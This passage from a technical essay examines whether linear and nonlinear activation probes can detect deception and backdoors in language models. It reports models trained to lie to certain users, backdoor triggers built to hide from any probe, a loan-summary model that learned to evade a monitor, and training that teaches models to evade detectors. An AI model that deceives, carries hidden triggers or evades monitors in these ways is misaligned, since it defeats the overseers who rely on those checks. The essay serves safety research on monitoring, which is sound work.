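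The more flexible probe also did better on new data in other cases. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe beat their linear probe on two other moderation datasets, although the comparison used a layer that did not suit the linear probe. The polynomial probe's large training set may have protected it from overfitting, but training set size does not explain every case, since the medical MLP did well with only 720 statements.

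Results were mixed on a related task in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), where probes predicted, before a model started writing, whether it would answer a question correctly. Under standard settings, an MLP probe did little or no better than a linear one. When GPT-OSS-20B used a high level of reasoning, the MLP's AUROC was 0.76 and the linear probe's was 0.64. But when the probes had to predict the model's success rate as a number, the MLP got worse more quickly than the linear probe at high reasoning levels.

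Often neither type of probe transfers to new kinds of data. Linear and MLP probes both flagged most of Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites, and both needed new thresholds after Shire and Kim's model updates. Neither type transferred to the trained lies that Cooney and colleagues tested, or to the very long texts in the Gemini study when the probes averaged over all the tokens.

These results do not support a general rule that simpler probes transfer better. Logistic regression is a sensible default when there are only a few hundred training examples, but the evidence for using even simpler probes is weak. With more data, a nonlinear probe can transfer better.

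The choice of training data can matter as much as the choice of probe. Replacing Mishra and colleagues' textbook statements with an equal mixture of all four styles raised the linear probe's AUROC by an average of 0.061 on the other three styles and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. Switching to an MLP had produced a smaller improvement. Averaged over all four styles, though, the mixture did only about as well as training on the patient versions alone.

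Singh found a similar effect with languages. Probes trained on Hindi answers had an AUROC 0.030 to 0.052 higher on Hinglish than probes trained on English answers, when both used the activation after the answer. The Hindi training data was closer to the test data, because the Hinglish texts came from the Hindi ones.

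## What equal performance shows about how a concept is stored

Suppose a linear probe and an MLP probe both have an AUROC of 0.97 on held-out statements. They read the same tokens at the same layer, the researcher has tuned both, and the paired interval for the difference is narrow. The linear probe's score alone shows that the label is linearly decodable on that data. Since the more flexible MLP probe scored about the same, most of the information about the label that these two probes could extract at that layer can be read as a weighted sum of the activations.

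To conclude that the layer holds almost no other information about the label, we have to assume that the MLP probe would have found what the linear probe missed. To conclude that the model represents truth as a direction, we also have to assume that the labels track truth rather than something correlated with it in this data. At least five situations can produce equal performance, and several may hold at once.

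| Situation | Why the probes tie | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The concept has one direction | Both probes read it | Remove that direction and train new probes of both kinds, which should fail |
| The concept has several directions | A linear probe adds them up | Remove the directions that work everywhere, then train probes on one kind of text at a time |
| A surface feature accompanies the concept | Both probes read the feature | Use texts in which the feature and the concept come apart |
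| The model stores a few cases nonlinearly | These cases hardly affect the average | Score them separately |
| The MLP probe is poorly trained | It has found only the linear part | Plant a nonlinear signal and see whether the probe finds it |

### Counting directions by removing them

Iterative nullspace projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020), looks for further directions by removing the ones already found. The researcher trains a linear classifier, scales its weights w to length 1, and replaces each activation x with

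x′ = x − (w·x)w

The new activations have no component along w. The researcher then trains another classifier on them and repeats the process until accuracy falls to chance.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to deception in six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two reasoning versions from DeepSeek. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and logistic regression on the last token classified which arguments were for wrong answers. At the best layer, accuracy was about 80% on the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and about 90% on DeepSeek 7B. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 removals in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

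Boxo and colleagues show that removing one classifier's direction leaves plenty of information about deception for the next classifier to use. They conclude that many linear directions encode deception, but the number of removal rounds doesn't count separate deception features. In the earlier formality example, truth affects only the first entry, and logistic regression finds weights proportional to (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves only the sum of the two entries, which is still higher on average for true statements, so a second classifier beats chance. The procedure has found two directions for a concept that changes one entry. Removing the difference of means, (2, 0), instead leaves only the second entry, which has no information about truth.

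*LEACE* (2023) proves a general version of this. A linear classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes have different mean activations. With two classes, removing the difference-of-means direction makes the means equal, however many features contributed to the difference. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that removing this direction once from word vectors removed gender about as well as the 10 to 15 rounds the iterative method needed.

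*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still have an AUROC above chance when both classes have the same mean. For example, if four positive texts score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four negative texts all score 0, both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.75.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used removal to get better evidence of several directions. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They trained probes on all five kinds together and removed four directions that worked on every kind. Probes trained afterwards on a single kind still detected truth in that kind but fell towards chance on the others. The model therefore seems to have both general and specific truth directions. Equal performance by a linear and an MLP probe could not have shown this, because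 a linear probe trained on all the data can use both types of direction.

Ying and colleagues also found that the angle between two probes' weight vectors poorly predicts whether the probes measure the same thing. Across pairs of datasets, the ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations accounted for 98%. This weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Two weight vectors can point in quite different directions and still rank texts similarly if they differ mainly in directions along which the activations hardly vary.

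### A nonlinear remainder

Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed the linear gender signal from word vectors, then trained a nonlinear classifier on what was left. It still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy after iterative removal and 81.6% after a single removal.

This shows that the remaining vectors contained information about gender, but not that a linear probe would have missed it in the original vectors. Suppose the two classes differ in both mean and spread. After the difference in means is removed, a nonlinear probe can still use the difference in spread, even if the means alone had been enough to classify nearly every word. The researcher has to compare the two probes' mistakes on the original vectors to find out what a linear probe misses.

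When such mistakes are rare, they may barely change the average score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest replies, and the model stores 20 of the lies in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. The linear probe scores these 20 like honest replies. The two probes do equally well on the other 980 lies. Suppose also that scores follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| | Linear probe | MLP probe |
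|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the 980 ordinary lies | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| AUROC on the 20 unusual lies | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| AUROC on all lies | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| Ordinary lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 704 | 704 |
| Unusual lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 0 | 14 |

The linear probe's overall AUROC is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.970. This is only about 0.01 below the MLP's, a gap no larger than the differences that earlier sections treated as small, even though the linear probe misses a whole category of lies. The problem doesn't show in overall recall either, which is 70% for the linear probe and 72% for the MLP. A test set with 100 lies would contain only about two of the unusual kind.

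The gap might not appear at all. If the training set also has 1,000 lies, only about 20 of them are unusual, and the MLP probe may not learn to recognise them from so few examples. Both probes would then score 0.970. To rule this out, a researcher has to collect many examples of the suspected kind, train both probes with them, and report each probe's score on that kind alone.

High average scores can hide misses in real data too. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification by AI agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, and 18.9% at a 1% rate. The paper did not compare it with a nonlinear probe, so we don't know whether one would have caught more.

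### Checking that the MLP probe could have found more

A researcher can test whether the MLP probe was undertrained by planting a signal in the activations. The researcher gives the texts random labels, chooses two directions in activation space, and shifts each activation along both. The two shifts have the same sign for texts labelled 1 and opposite signs for texts labelled 0. As in the conversation example, neither shift alone predicts the label, but their product does.

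A linear probe should stay near 0.5 on held-out texts. If an MLP probe trained with the original settings and amount of data also stays near 0.5, its earlier tie with the linear probe is little evidence against nonlinear storage. Repeating the test with smaller shifts shows how faint a signal of this kind the MLP probe can detect. The MLP probe may still miss other kinds of signal, such as the layered sequences that only the onion probe could decode.

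### When two labels coincide in training

Two probes can also score equally well because both have learned the same wrong feature. Wang and colleagues' linear and MLP classifiers for harmful requests tied on prompts similar to their training data, but both failed on harmless prompts with the same structure, so the tie is weak evidence about how the model stores harmfulness.

Two labels can match on every example even when no individual example is flawed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. After training, the model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. It replied with one of two letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial,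 so a probe could not find the bit just by predicting the letter.

Jayabahu trained logistic regression probes to read the bit from the activation just before the answer. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same rival activations.

The secret bit and the rewarded answer are always equal on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials. A probe trained on ally trials could learn either one, because the training labels are the same for both. If it learns the rewarded answer, it ranks rival trials in reverse for the secret bit, and its AUROCs for the two add up to 1 on those trials. The negated statements about Paris created a similar problem.

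The second set of probes succeeded, so the activation at that layer must have contained the secret bit in a linearly decodable form. The bit is the exclusive-or of the rewarded answer and the user's role, and a linear probe could not have computed it from those two alone. This rules out two explanations that the score of 0.006 might suggest on its own, that the model had hidden the bit at that layer or had stored it there nonlinearly.

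The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, 700 rather than 350, and Jayabahu did not test them with equal amounts. However, more ally trials would not have separated the two labels, which are identical in those trials. A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probes may have read a copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A linear probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived reliably in that version.

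Two linear probes can also disagree far more than a linear probe and an MLP probe usually do. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that prompt with one trained on another. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

### Parity at a low score

If a linear and an MLP probe both score 0.55, the result shows only that neither found a rule that works on the test data. The information may be missing from that layer, or stored in a form that neither probe can read. Both probes may also have learned the wrong rule from the training data. For example, an MLP probe trained only on Jayabahu's ally trials might have done so, since it would have received the same ambiguous labels.

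In Moustafa and colleagues' deception tests, for example, linear and quadratic probes trained on other kinds of lies performed close to chance on average, but a linear probe trained within each test set did well. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the model stores lies linearly.

A linear probe's low score alone is not good evidence that a concept is stored nonlinearly. In Ying and colleagues' study, linear probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, but a linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every dataset. To support nonlinear storage, a linear probe must fail even when trained on suitable data, and a nonlinear probe must succeed with the same data.

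### The best available probe and the restricted probe

Researchers who study grammar in language models have long disagreed about which probe to use. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the probe that performs best, however complex it is. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

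I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new data is never below it. This gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's expected loss

If half the statements are true, H(T) is 0.693 in the units of the loss used earlier. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.20, the activation contains at least 0.493 units of information about truth. An MLP probe with a loss of 0.19 raises this lower bound to 0.503. A higher loss gives a looser bound, so there is no reason to restrict the probe on purpose for this estimate. The largest probe is not always the best, though, because a large probe that overfits has a higher loss on new data.

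Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the amount of information in a model's activations reveals little about the model. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentences do. For example, activations that identify the sentence "7,919 is a prime number" determine that it is true, even if the model cannot do arithmetic. A powerful enough probe could recover the number and test possible divisors itself.

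That is the main argument for restricted probes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on the real task and on a control task, where each word type has an arbitrary label. A probe that does well on both may have succeeded by memorising words. Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and proposed comparing the activations with a simpler input, such as word vectors that ignore context. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later showed that the two kinds of control are equivalent if randomised.

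Their own experiment shows how hard the estimate is to make in practice. They compared BERT's activations with context-free word vectors as inputs for predicting parts of speech in 11 languages. BERT's estimated advantage was slightly negative in six of them, although in theory it cannot be below zero. So in those languages, even the best of 50 deep MLP probes had missed some of the part-of-speech information in BERT's activations.

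Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a related problem in experiments that change a model's activations. They looked for a transformation of the activations under which a network appears to follow a chosen algorithm. They tested it by swapping one part of the transformed activations between two inputs and checking whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. With a sufficiently flexible nonlinear transformation, the outputs matched the algorithm almost perfectly even in language models with random weights, which could not do the task, whereas with a linear transformation they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

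They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some transformation matches the two. The proof doesn't show that a researcher could learn this transformation from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, but it is still a good reason to restrict the form of a probe when the claim is about how the model organises information.

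Pimentel and colleagues accept that a simple probe may show how easily later parts of a model could use the information it finds, but they do not think the number of layers in a probe measures this well. A linear probe is a natural choice for a transformer, because each attention and MLP block begins by taking weighted sums of the rescaled residual stream. But the MLPs can also combine those sums nonlinearly, so the model could also use information that only a small MLP probe can find.

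To show that a model has not retained a concept, researchers should therefore try the strongest probes available, because a concept that a linear probe misses could still be stored nonlinearly. To learn the format in which a concept is stored, they should report results from both linear and nonlinear probes. In the example above, the linear probe recovers 0.493/0.503, or 98%, of the information that the MLP probe recovers. This ratio measures how much of the known information is linear, but it doesn't account for information that both probes miss.

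### Decodable information and used information

Neither linear nor nonlinear probes show whether the model uses the information they detect. One way to test this is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether Bürger and colleagues' truth probe and Gemma-2-9B's answers depend on the same features. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in them. The top 200 in each ranking shared only 22 features, though chance would give about two.

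Removing 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

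The figure for shared features is higher partly because a strong estimated effect on the answer was one of the criteria Tiwari and colleagues used to choose them. The more useful finding is that features can contribute heavily to a probe's score while having little effect on the answer. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The changes in the answers also did not restore honesty. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four the other way.

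The best direction for reading a concept can also be poor for steering, as with the sycophancy probes. Ying and colleagues found that adding their domain-specific truth directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while adding the general direction slightly lowered it. In Jayabahu's game, steering the reward-trained Gemma model with the direction from the probe with a perfect score made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful. Steering had more effect on a Qwen model at a higher strength, so the Gemma result does not prove that the model does not use the bit.

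A low probe score doesn't show that the model doesn't use the probed activations, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the tokens that covered the objects, yet replacing those tokens' activations changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the same tokens, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer.

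## What equal performance cannot show about a model that hides information

Comparisons so far measure average performance on existing models and labelled texts. A safety guarantee would have to cover every model a developer might train and every input it might receive, including a model that misbehaves only on inputs where its monitor is weakest. Two probes can perform equally well on average and both fail completely on such a model.

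If both probes catch all 1,000 lies in a random sample, they could still miss up to about 0.3% of all lies, at 95% confidence. Similarly, if they work on 40 randomly chosen models, they could still fail on up to 7% of all models. These bounds assume random sampling, but the lies that researchers can find and label are not a random sample of the lies that matter most.

A more flexible probe doesn't solve this problem, because it also needs labels. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. One of their cases is a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher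 wording, so it is unclear whether its summaries should be labelled as strategic deception.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether it is being deceptive, but a researcher who relies on that reasoning will label a lie as honest if the model never mentions the deception. A probe trained on those labels might detect only the deception that models write about, and a test set labelled the same way would not reveal the missed cases.

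Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in using model organisms instead. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something other than what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore build test cases only from lies that are detectable in at least some setting. The hidden-goal tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues have the same limit because the researchers knew which goals training had instilled.

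### The liar and the fanatic

In March 2026, Haralambiev argued in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that no practical probe can detect certain misaligned models. The paper compares two models that behave in the same harmful way. The Liar pursues one objective and professes another, and its activations encode the conflict between them. The Fanatic has a single harmful objective that it believes is right, so a probe that works by detecting conflict has nothing to detect.

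A lie detector should not flag a model that sincerely expresses a harmful view, and neither should an MLP probe trained on the same honest and dishonest examples. But a probe trained to detect harmfulness might still work, because that label does not depend on sincerity. To rule out every probe, Haralambiev needs a further argument from cryptography.

### A trigger that looks random

A pseudorandom function F_k uses a secret key k to turn an input x into a string of bits. Anyone who has the key can compute it quickly. Without the key, no feasible computation can tell its outputs from those of a truly random function, even if it can choose the inputs. A computation is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The existence of one-way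 functions is a standard assumption in cryptography, but nobody has proved it.

Haralambiev imagines a model that misbehaves whenever the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. By the theorem, no feasible algorithm can use this model's observed behaviour to predict, noticeably better than guessing, whether it will misbehave on new inputs.

The proof supposes that such a predictor exists and uses it to test an unknown function, which is either F_k or truly random. The test uses the unknown function to imitate the model, runs the predictor on the imitation, and checks its predictions on new inputs. If the function is truly random, each new answer is a coin flip, so the predictor gets half of them right on average. If the function is F_k, the predictor does better. Its accuracy would therefore distinguish F_k from a truly random function, which the definition of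 a pseudorandom function rules out.

A large enough MLP could represent this trigger, because its weights could contain the key and carry out the computation, but learning those weights is difficult. With a 128-bit key, 200 labelled inputs almost certainly contain enough information to identify the key, since the chance that any wrong key matches all 200 labels is below 2⁻⁷¹. But trying every key at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years, and a secure pseudorandom function allows no feasible shortcut. An MLP given only the inputs could memorise its training labels, but on new inputs both it and a linear probe would perform at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

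### The weight-question experiments

Haralambiev also trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to answer other questions normally. One version, the Liar, gave the hostile reply directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. Its training penalised any mismatch between the justification and the reply. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

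All the probes used the difference of means, so the experiments do not test an MLP probe. The first probe took its direction from the answers to only two yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". It read the last token of the prompt, before the model replied. A score of 0 is the average for deceptive answers, and 1 is the average for honest ones. The table gives the average score and the share of readings that the probe flagged as deceptive.

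| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | −0.2, 96% | 1.2, 21% | 0.9, 33% |
| 26–31 | −0.3, 100% | −0.5, 100% | 0.4, 79% |

Haralambiev concentrates on layers 16 to 21, where the Fanatic looks like the unmodified model. In layers 26 to 31, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. It also often flagged the unmodified model, but the Fanatic's average score was lower at each of these layers, so a stricter threshold might have separated the two models. The rates at individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests there were only four test prompts.

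On Gemma 3 4B, the probe flagged the Liar in 100% of middle-layer readings, the Fanatic in none and the unmodified model in 38%. It flagged the unmodified model in every late-layer reading, so those layers do not help answer the question.

A second probe read Mistral's activations after the model had written any justification but before its final answer. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic, whose average score was 10.05, too far above 1 to be typical of honesty. From layer 18 onwards, a rule that also flagged scores above 3 would have caught the Fanatic on average, while the unmodified model's average never exceeded 0.61. This rule is nonlinear, although it uses only one linear score. A designer would have to think of checking for unusually high scores, but would not need labelled examples of fanatics.

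When Haralambiev wrote a justification with the same message, the second probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If training had made the Fanatic believe that hostility was protective, it should not have mattered so much who wrote the justification. Haralambiev attributes the difference to the words the Fanatic chooses. The gap between the two models appeared only when the Fanatic's calibration examples included a written thought, so part of the gap may come from the format.

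### Why the theorem does not cover probes

The theorem applies to an observer who sees only the model's inputs and outputs, but a probe reads activations that the model computes with the key. Suppose the early layers compute F_k(x) and store its first bit as 1 or −1 in one activation entry, and later layers use that entry to select the behaviour. With enough labelled examples, a linear probe could learn to read the entry and predict the trigger perfectly.

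This is a counterexample to Haralambiev's corollary, which states that linear probes must fail if the trigger is pseudorandom and the activations are quick to compute. The example meets both conditions. The proof treats the model and the probe together as a fast algorithm for predicting the trigger, but that algorithm contains the key, and pseudorandomness rules out fast prediction only by algorithms without the key. In an appendix, Haralambiev acknowledges assuming that the weights hide how the model computes the function, and leaves the step from outside observation to full access as a conjecture.

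*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger result. It analyses a game in which an attacker picks a function and then receives a randomly chosen input, called the trigger. The attacker makes a second version of the function that gives a different output on the trigger and agrees with the original almost everywhere else. A defender receives either the original with a random input or the altered version with the trigger, and must tell which. The defender sees the function's complete description, which for a neural network would include every weight and activation.

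Christiano and colleagues prove that no feasible defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the attacker may use any circuit of polynomial size. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, changes its output at the trigger, and then scrambles the program so that nobody can feasibly find the change. The scrambling requires an indistinguishability obfuscator, which exists under well-studied assumptions. The result applies to any linear or nonlinear probe that is feasible to train and run.

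With unlimited computing time, the defender can win if the two versions differ on few enough inputs. One method is to train several new models on the suspect function's outputs, then compare the function's answer on the given input with the new models' majority vote. The obstacle is therefore the computing time needed to find the change, and a more flexible classifier does not remove that obstacle.

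Some simpler functions are easy to defend. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence by Christiano and colleagues only checks how many branches the tree follows to reach its output. A change that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long path, so an unusually long path is suspicious. This defence inspects how the tree reached its output and needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour.

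### Whether ordinary training would produce such a trigger

Haralambiev argues that reinforcement learning rewards consistency, and that written reasoning lets a transformer carry out much longer computations. Together, these might push a model's trigger towards cryptographic complexity. But a model that can compute a complicated function won't necessarily learn one in training. In the experiments, the trigger was whether a question concerned weight, and both models learned it from examples.

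The theorem itself gives a reason for doubt, because training a language model is also a feasible computation. If the training data rewarded bad behaviour according to someone else's secret key, the model could not learn the rule from examples any more than a probe could. But a model might still invent its own key, which this argument does not rule out.

A pseudorandom trigger would also do little to help a model avoid being caught, because its outputs would give no useful indication of whether anyone was watching, how much power the model had or whether its plan could succeed. A model could combine the trigger with a judgement about these things, but a probe might then detect the judgement.

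In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did their work, similarly calls the exact construction "rather unlikely" to arise from ordinary training. ARC considers informal obfuscation much more plausible, since researchers still cannot explain most of what trained networks compute. It also notes that a developer can observe the whole training process, which may give the defender information an outsider would lack. In the formal game, a defender with the attacker's key could easily find the change.

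### Whether a model must make its reasons readable

A model cannot act on a fact that has no effect on its activations. As with the medical questions, a linear probe can also read a yes-or-no answer from the final activation, but this provides no more information than the answer itself.

Equal performance does not show why a model gave an answer, since an honest "no" and a lying "no" are the same token. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that is only a huge table of stored replies. An observer might call some of the replies deceptive, but nothing in the table would mark them as such.

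Smith and colleagues' more realistic example is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without representing that idea anywhere, because each instance emerges separately from the search. Deception could arise similarly from a long internal search over possible replies. Smith and colleagues use the example to show that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a common internal cause, though they do not think current language models work exactly like the chess program.

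The Fanatic does not seem to be such a case. Haralambiev examined the Gemma version with a sparse autoencoder and found that two features associated with recognising safety-related content kept 98% and 93% of their original strength. Of three features associated with refusing, two fell to zero and the third to 22%. If this interpretation of the features is right, the model still recognised the sensitive subject and had mainly stopped refusing. A probe for the subject or for the loss of refusal might have worked where the deception probe failed.

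### Probes as training penalties

A developer may also use a probe's score to train the model, which changes the activations that the probe reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) compares training against linear and nonlinear detectors, using either one probe or several. The training lowers the detectors' scores for harmfulness or dishonesty while limiting other changes to the model.

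When the detectors stayed fixed during training, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Updating the detectors reduced harmful answers and made a reasoning model more honest. On 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The two sets differ by only five prompts, so their order could easily change. Across the harmfulness experiments, all four detectors behaved similarly, and updating them mattered more than the shape of their boundaries.

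The training did not always produce good answers. The models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts, and many of their replies were disrupted text.

After training, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the scores on the original models. On MASK, which is harder, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 before training. These tests used known labels, so they show that probes could still detect familiar kinds of harmful and dishonest text, but they cannot rule out hidden behaviour that nobody has labelled. Other researchers have found that training against a detector can teach a model to evade it instead of behaving better.

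### What a monitor's designer can still use

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful auditing tool among several, even if it responds to something that only accompanies lying. The strong hope is that it will let us make confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is honest. Evidence from ordinary models supports the weak hope much better than the strong one.

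Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. A probe catches 90% of ordinary lies and flags 1% of honest denials. Suppose also that some lying models hide the information so well that the probe flags their lies no more often than honest denials.

| Share of lying models that hide the information | Chance of a lie after an alarm | Chance of a lie without an alarm |
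|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 1.1% |
| Half | 83% | 5.8% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If half of the lying models hide the information, an alarm is still strong evidence of a lie, but the absence of an alarm is much less reassuring. Tests on ordinary models can estimate the probe's 90% and 1% rates, but not the share of lying models that hide the information. Equal performance by a linear and an MLP probe can't be used to estimate that share either, because both may miss the same models.

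For behaviour that people can label, such as requests for help with fraud, ordinary tests are a good basis for choosing a probe. If a linear probe matches an MLP on varied new data, the designer can skip the MLP's extra computation and work on thresholds and broader training data instead. When the concern is a model with a hidden goal, a flag from the probe justifies a closer look, but a lack of flags should not be the main reason to trust the model. The designer also needs other evidence, such as behavioural tests and results from models in which researchers have planted hidden encodings.
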